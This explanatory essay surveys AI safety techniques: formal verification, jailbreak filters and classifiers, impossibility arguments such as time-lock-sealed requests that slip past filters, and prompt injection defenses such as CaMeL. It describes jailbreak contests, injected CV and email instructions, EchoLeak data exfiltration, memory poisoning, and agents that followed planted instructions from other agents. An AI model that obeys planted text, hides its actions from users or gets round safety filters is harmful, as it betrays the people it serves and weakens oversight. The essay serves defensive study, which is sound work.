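A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Ideally it produces a proof. Otherwise, it could give an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computation increases.

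The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, without examining the AI system that produced it. If an AI system proposed new settings for a power grid, for instance, the verifier would need to prove only that those settings were safe. This avoids the problem of the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

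Proofs apply to symbols, so an engineer can prove that a spacecraft's landing program has no bugs, and the craft may still crash because of wind or a broken part. The most worrying uses of AI involve people, living cells and societies, for which there are no complete equations. Even with perfect equations, someone would still need to measure the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells.

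They offer several replies. The world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and that the verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps according to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula makes the uncertainty explicit, but the guarantee weakens quickly over long periods. Applying it also requires estimating ε, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations where it matters most.

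People are especially hard to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a very powerful AI system. The team propose listing a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. That seems workable for a self-driving car, but for a chatbot, a realistic range would include people who misuse innocent advice, and then hardly any advice would be provably safe.

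Their most interesting reply is that an AI system can carry out a complicated harmful plan only if it can predict the world well, so if such a system is possible, a good enough world model is too. But a safety proof must cover every route an attacker could take, even though the attacker needs only one that works. The reply also doesn't help with a jailbroken model that gives dangerous instructions to someone who does the planning.

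Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make the result a guarantee as most people would understand the word. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But that theory gave engineers good estimates and safety margins, not proofs that a bridge would stand.

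In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made the related complaint that many papers on the subject substantially over-claim. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several. Supporters also accept that much remains to be done. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research goals but says they "remain challenging to construct".

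Even with a perfect proof, someone who uses a model over the internet can't tell whether the system that answers is the one the proof describes. Checking would require inspecting the company's hardware and software, and the company could change either the next day.

### AI systems that write proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that AI would make proofs much easier to find. Writing proofs suits AI systems well because a small, trustworthy program can check a proof, whoever wrote it. There has been some progress on the tools. For example, an AI assistant helped write Vibecheck, the competition runner-up. But Vibecheck verifies small networks, and it didn't change the number of cases that a hard network can produce or how loose the bounds are in a deep one.

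A more promising approach is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into Python code, and the team then proved in the language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that never appeared in training. The guarantee applies only to the code, so anyone who wants it has to run the code instead of the network.

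This works only for knowledge that someone can write down as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. Most conversation relies on the second kind of knowledge.

AI systems can also draft world models and specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues want them to. A proof checker can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but not that the specification matches what people meant, so a mistake in the specification would pass every later check. For now, people have to check the specification by reading it, which they can do for a robot arm or a sorting program but not yet for a specification of "harmful".

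## Can filters around a model prevent misuse?

Nobody can prove that a large language model will never give harmful help, so developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and then put filters around the models. These filters, also called classifiers, learn from examples, so they will miss some attacks and block some innocent users. A filter's practical value depends on how much work an attacker must do to get past it and how many innocent users it blocks.

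### The layers around a deployed model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the most capable model the company has released. If a user asked Astra about growing a dangerous virus, several of these safeguards would apply in turn.

1. OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse such requests, including disguised ones.
2. In higher-risk settings, activation classifiers watch the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.
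3. A fast classifier decides whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model works out what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks the high-risk ones.
4. Accounts that set off these monitors too often go to further automated review, and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can then make the model refuse more of that user's requests, remove some capabilities or ban the account.

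Layers of defense help most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose refusal training misses one attack in 10 and a filter misses one in 20. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 200 gets past both, but if refusal training also misses every attack the filter misses, one in 20 does. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason. However, attackers look for inputs that beat every layer at once, so multiplying the two rates underestimates how many attacks succeed.

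The first layer of defense, the model's own refusals, has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its older models.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice trying to build a weapon needs many detailed and reliable answers, so an attack that yields one answer does much less harm.

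Their constitution lists, in ordinary language, what the filter should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers on each topic. The team then translate and reword these examples, add known kinds of jailbreak, and train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the model when that estimate passes a threshold.

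To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five.

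These results overstate the filters' protection in some ways and understate it in others. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any product. The automated grader gave points for long answers stuffed with technical detail, so some of the best-scoring attacks were less useful than they looked. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak worked because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter triggered.

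Even the most successful tester got fully detailed answers to only six questions across all their attempts. An attacker with a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that partial success may not be enough. But real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can look up a missing one elsewhere.

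The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and more examples of harmless content. It increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human contest did not cover this version, so the thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rate are evidence about different systems.

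### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the practical kind of system with human participants. The old output classifier checked answers without the user's request, so it missed those that look harmful only alongside the request. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which checks both together but takes 50% more compute to run.

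They brought the cost down with a linear probe, a very simple activation classifier. At each token *t* it calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} a_t + b)$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the list of the model's activations from all its layers, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the team put its cost at about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

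Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations can open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% on that paragraph. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

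In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of their scores. The two make rather different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone.

Testers attacked four versions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

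| System | Cost, with the first system as 100 | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

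The costs are for the filters only. If the first system added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did, the last system would add less than 1%.

That saving is the best-supported result. The last system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, with one in 1,736 hours of testing, which took 30 hours to find. But at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the prizes and questions between tests. They compare their false-refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

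The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system depends on how the term is defined. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions at half the detail. But elsewhere in the paper, a jailbreak is universal if it works on most questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability did. Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A contest can therefore run for hundreds of hours and still miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find.

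Getting past the filter may also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Defenders can't rely on this, because Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses in the later Opus 4.6.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as an unguarded one. The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Filters trained on one subject do little to protect others, and AISI suspects that subjects with few innocent uses are easier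 to guard.

AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

According to its *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing that family of models. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a second-hand account of the card in a blog post by the vendor Penligent. AISI had extensive grey-box access, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

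The latest results are better, but they come from the developer. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards, were told which layer had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that helped with writing exploits, and it added protections against them. The system card's chapter on safeguards includes no jailbreak result from AISI, so Astra can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5.

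FAR.AI compared companies in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
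|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks, $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |

If Penligent's account is right, AISI broke the GPT-5.6 safeguards that this toolkit failed to break. The two results are compatible because the toolkit assembles attacks from known parts, while AISI's experts learn from each failure. FAR.AI itself found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models.

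An attacker who gives up on Claude can try another model, such as Grok. A strong filter therefore protects the public only from misuse that requires capabilities more weakly guarded models lack. This protection is temporary because equally capable models become cheaper to build, but AISI argues that the delay is useful because it gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

### Repeated attempts and false alarms

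An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 independent tries succeeds at least once in 1,000 tries with a probability of 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose instead that each try succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure gets the account banned with probability *q*. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success before a ban}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *q* at 1%, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 9%. If *q* is 10%, it falls to 1%. An attacker can open new accounts, but would need about ten to get back to roughly 60% when *q* is 1%, and about 100 when *q* is 10%. Banning therefore forces the attacker to get more accounts that the company doesn't recognise as belonging to the same person, which is harder than making more attempts.

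This calculation may overstate the defender's chances. Attackers can practise on an open-weight model, where nobody is monitoring them, and then attack the filtered model with a method that needs few tries. Once they have a universal jailbreak, later attempts are no longer independent, because the jailbreak keeps working until the developer notices and blocks it.

A filter with a low false-alarm rate can still block many legitimate requests. For example, blocking 0.1% of a billion legitimate requests would stop a million of them. If another 1,000 requests were dangerous and the filter caught 950, more than 99.9% of everything it blocked would still be legitimate.

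A company can't ban people for a single alarm, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. Banning after five alarms would ban only about 0.4% of these users, while an attacker who sets off an alarm on every second try would be banned after about ten tries. But a virologist whose work triggers the filter 1% of the time would almost certainly lose their account within 1,000 requests.

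Trusted-access programmes exist for people like the virologist. In tests of legitimate security work, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved showing that a flaw could be exploited. With the fewer restrictions applied to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Ordinary users get the stricter version, and OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

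Tightening a filter usually makes it block more harmless requests too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology questions and 1% of harmless ones. On the same test, Astra refused 82.9% and 4.7%, respectively.

A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive. When the cyber filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request as risky, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to the system card *Claude Fable 5*. A user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

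### What the impossibility proofs assume

A practical filter is meant to make attacks take longer to find and to help the company catch attackers before they succeed. Several theorists have argued that filtering must fail, based on results showing that under certain assumptions some attack always exists, or that no filter can be right every time. These results don't show how long an attacker would take to find the attack, or whether the company would catch them first.

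Glukhov and colleagues, in *LLM Censorship* (2023), distinguish filters that judge meaning from filters that judge only form, such as a list of banned words. They show that judging meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right verdict on every text. For example, a language model can write computer programs, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. But a filter doesn't need to judge every program correctly, because it can block any it cannot judge, though it will then block more harmless ones too.

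Their other argument, which is more troubling in practice, is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces and combine them into something harmful. This works only if each piece is acceptable by itself and the filter doesn't connect them. Monitoring a whole account helps, but not against someone who spreads the questions over several accounts or companies. The attacker must also know how to divide the task and reassemble the answers, which rules out many of the novices Sharma and colleagues were most worried about.

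Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider the model without a filter. If training makes a behaviour rare but leaves it some probability, then within their framework there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. A simple version treats the model as a mixture of a good model and a bad one, with a small weight α on the bad one. If each sentence of the prompt is *r* times likelier to come from the bad model, then after *n* sentences

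$$\text{odds of bad behaviour} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r^{n}$$

If α is one in a million and *r* is 2, twenty sentences bring the odds to about even, and thirty bring the probability to 99.9%. The argument requires that the model behaves like such a mixture, that suitable sentences exist, and that the prompt can be long enough. The argument covers only the model, so a separate filter can still block the answer, which is a reason to add one.

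Ball and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), aim at the filter. They use time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way of sealing a message so that opening it takes a long series of steps, which extra processors can't speed up much. Sealing a message is quick even when opening it takes a huge number of steps, *t*. Suppose that a puzzle holds one of two messages, and that a filter can carry out at most *t*<sup>ε</sup> steps in sequence, for some ε below 1. Its chance of guessing which message is inside is then at most

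$$\frac{1}{2} + \mu(\lambda)$$

where μ(λ) shrinks rapidly towards zero as the message length λ grows. A filter much faster than the model therefore can't tell a sealed dangerous request from a sealed harmless one, although the model has time to open both.

This attack works only if such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The model must also carry out the long calculation without a mistake and then follow the message's instructions, and the filter must let sealed messages through. A company could refuse them, since few customers need to send text that the filter can't read. It could also use an activation classifier. Once the model has opened a message, the contents may show up in the model's activations, where a probe could detect them with little compute, without doing the calculation.

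## Can an AI agent safely read text written by an attacker?

Chatbot filters mainly guard against users who want something harmful. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because strangers can plant instructions in the web pages, emails and files it reads.

Developers have two main defenses against instructions planted in the text an agent reads. They can train the model to ignore them, which has made successful attacks much rarer but can't guarantee safety. They can also design the system so that a model that follows them can't do much harm. This second approach provides guarantees, but for fewer kinds of task.

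### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website makes a command by adding whatever a visitor types to the end of "find the customer called ...". A visitor who types a name followed by a second command may get the database to carry out both. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old. It peaked around 2010 and is now rare, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

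Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets the command before inserting the visitor's text, so whatever the visitor types is treated only as a name and not as part of the command.

A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to process as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. David C gives the example of an assistant that scores CVs for a recruiter, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the assistant to approve it. A developer can put markers around the CV to separate it from the recruiter's instructions, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model tend to respect them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

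A database never has to act on the meaning of a customer's name, but an assistant is useful because what it reads affects what it does. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, the user probably wants the calendar changed. A boundary that stopped all outside text from affecting the assistant's actions would also make it much less helpful.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone without special powers tricks into using its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore wants designers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the consequences.

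### Training the model to rank its sources

The training approach teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while instructions in web pages, files and other tool outputs have no authority. In training, the model sees conflicts between these sources and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one.

OpenAI generates many of the conflicts with GPT-Red, an attacker model that keeps looking for injections that work. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of injections hidden in outside material fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. But GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the test, so these results may be a poor guide to how the models would handle an attacker who works differently.

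The security firm Gray Swan runs a test, used by several developers, that draws on attacks people devised in its public contests. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results Anthropic published in July. OpenAI published its own results in September.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts (Anthropic's figures) | Success within 15 attempts (OpenAI's figures) |
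|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Sol did worse in OpenAI's version than in Anthropic's. If Astra's rate fell by the same proportion as Sol's under Anthropic's version, it would be about 6%, still three times that of Opus 5. This is a rough guess, since Sol is the only model in both columns.

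A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. That rate is low, but an attacker can put one text on a page that many agents visit. If 100,000 agents read it and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 200 would. The test also uses attacks collected before the developers ran it, and low success rates for fixed attacks have misled researchers before. The trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra on 18.3% of attempts, compared with OpenAI's average of 3.32%, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The tasks also differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap.

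Training an agent on more prompt injections doesn't always protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that became easier to hijack after training on more of them, and warns that a large collection of injections may consist of one attack repeated many times.

### Browsers, screens and repeated attempts

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported in early 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

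An attacker's chance of success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a very strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 99% within 100. The model evidently resists almost everything in some situations and fails quickly in others, so an attacker does better to look for a weak situation than to keep trying a strong one.

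Browser agents have improved most. In May 2026, safeguards reduced the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. About two months later, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios, and it does not measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

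Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

### What the public contests found

People who can invent new attacks are a harder test for an agent than a fixed collection of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a three-week contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

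To win, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also keep that action out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the user asks which emails are urgent. A planted email gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal list and misses the deadline. Nasr and colleagues similarly required the agent in their contest to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

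Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady pace for every model, with little sign that they were running out of ideas.

Under the rules, contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger who plants text on a web page usually has neither advantage. But contestants had only one planted text to work with and couldn't follow it up when the agent responded.

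The organisers then retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. So an attacker gains a lot by practising on the strongest model available. Developers who train their models in similar ways may also share the same weaknesses.

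### Size, capability and training

Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on difficult science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The organisers conclude that a model's family and training affect its vulnerability more than its capability does. They note that Zou and colleagues found the same in the 2025 contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

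Larger, more capable models are sometimes more robust than smaller ones in the same family. Opus 4.5 was more robust than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), which was more robust than the small Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). This pattern reversed in OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.6 family, where the most capable model, Sol, did worst and Luna did best, with a rate of 2.94%. But Sol did best of the three in Gray Swan's test, and the attacker in *Climbing the Hill* beat Luna far more often than Terra. Because the results vary this much between tests, an average from one test is a poor basis for choosing between the three models.

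Small models can also improve without getting larger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, did so. This is more evidence that training is the main cause.

### CaMeL, step by step

A developer who assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled needs another way to protect the user. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed one in April 2023. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* describes a system in which one model plans and has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a second model that has no tools.

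CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, repairs a flaw in that design. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

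First, the planning model turns the request into a short program. It has seen the request and nothing else. The program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a language model, then runs the program line by line. At the second and third lines it calls the reading model, which is given the notes and has to answer in a fixed form, such as an email address. The planning model doesn't receive the answers. It has already written the program, which refers to them only by the names `address` and `title`.

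As it goes, the interpreter labels each value with where it came from. If it makes a value *c* from *a* and *b*, then *c* inherits the sources of both:

$$S(c) = S(a) \cup S(b)$$

Here *S* is the set of sources. The address comes from the notes, so its label includes the notes. The document comes from the user's files, but its label also includes the notes because they determined which file it was. Labels can also record who is allowed to read something.

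Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy. A simple policy allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. The interpreter sends the email if Bob is in the user's contacts, but stops and prompts the user if the address is unknown.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The reading model then returns the wrong address. In Willison's original design, the assistant would have sent the document to the attacker, because the plan was intact and only a value in it was false. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address is unknown and came from an untrusted file, so it doesn't send the email without approval.

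### What the design guarantees

Text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before anyone opened the notes. It also can't get a value past a check that the policy requires. This holds however persuasive the text is and however many times the attacker tries, provided the interpreter has no bugs, the user's request is genuine and the policy is correct.

Willison thinks this provides a different kind of security from training or filters. In his view, a defence that stops 99% of attacks fails, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That standard seems right for an assistant that can spend money, but it is too strict for one that only summarises the news, because a rare failure there does little damage.

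CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the reading model's answers are true. The attacker could change the document's name but not Bob's address, so that Bob receives the company's payroll. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this. A policy that also checks whether Bob may read the file would block it, but the attacker could still substitute another file that Bob can read. And if the user had asked only for a summary of the notes, the attacker could falsify the summary without triggering any check, because displaying text to the user is a normal action.

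Results on AgentDojo give some idea of how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and completes a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure than Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. PIGuard, the most robust of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested, made the assistant much less useful.

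Other companies are working on the same principle, known as information-flow control. Microsoft's FIDES system tracks data to block injections by fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which recipients are trusted, which files may leave the company and which payments need approval. Strict rules stop more attacks but constantly interrupt the user. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble thinking through such rules himself. He hopes for good default settings and a clear interface.

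When a policy doesn't clearly allow or forbid an action, asking the user makes security depend on someone who may be tired. Willison points to Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. If a user approves one bad request in 20 without reading it, an attacker who can cause 20 such requests should expect to succeed about once. The mathematical guarantee ensures only that the system asks, so it still holds when the user approves a bad request.

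### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL needs to write its program before reading anything untrusted, which isn't possible for some requests. If the user says "do what Julia asks in her email", the steps are in the email. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* points out that the planning model can't make a plan in this case. Letting the reading model pass more context to the planning model would give the attacker a way in.

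The same problem affects more ordinary work. A coding agent runs code, reads the error message and decides what to try next, but the message may contain text from a package that a stranger wrote. A planner could prepare for a few outcomes in advance, but hardly for all. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept this limit. Their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for more security.

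*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that planning models will fail at fewer tasks as they get better at writing code. That would help where a plan is possible but difficult, though not with Julia's email.

### Memory and groups of agents

A prompt injection normally ends with the session, but it can last longer if the agent has long-term memory. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the security company Forcepoint demonstrated this with a travel assistant. The assistant's browser tool fetched a page that looked like a travel advisory and passed on its hidden text along with the visible text. The assistant then stored a fake booking company in memory as a trusted fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended that company, and there was no longer a suspicious page to inspect.

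Forcepoint proposes scoring each new memory for risk and rejecting, isolating or flagging the risky ones. But a score is another filter, and fluent false statements about a supplier look much like true ones. Memories could instead keep labels like CaMeL's, so that a fact from a web page would still be treated as web text months later. Most of what an assistant learns comes from outside, though, so after a year nearly everything it remembered might be labeled untrusted, and it would have to ask for approval constantly.

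Groups of agents create a similar difficulty, because one agent's output is another's input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with injections that spread from agent to agent, which can start, for example, with text an attacker has stored in a company database. If one agent reads that text and sends a message to a second agent that trusts messages from other agents, the separation inside each agent no longer protects either of them. The labels would have to be passed along with the message, and every agent in the group would have to enforce them.

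Models vary greatly in how readily they follow instructions from other agents. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are likely much higher than in ordinary use, and Astra's 0% comes from a single artificial setting.

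### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-known case from 2025 is EchoLeak, a flaw in an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant send out sensitive documents without the user clicking on anything. The user saw only a normal summary of the inbox. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) uses EchoLeak to argue that companies now have to protect their agents from manipulation, as they do their staff. Collard works for a company that sells security training, but the flaw is real and is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

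Attackers have since begun to plant injections on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (April 2026) summarised searches by Google and Forcepoint. Google, which scans two to three billion pages a month, found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of the planted texts were pranks. Others were meant to steal passwords for online services or delete files, and one, aimed at agents that can make payments, contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment.

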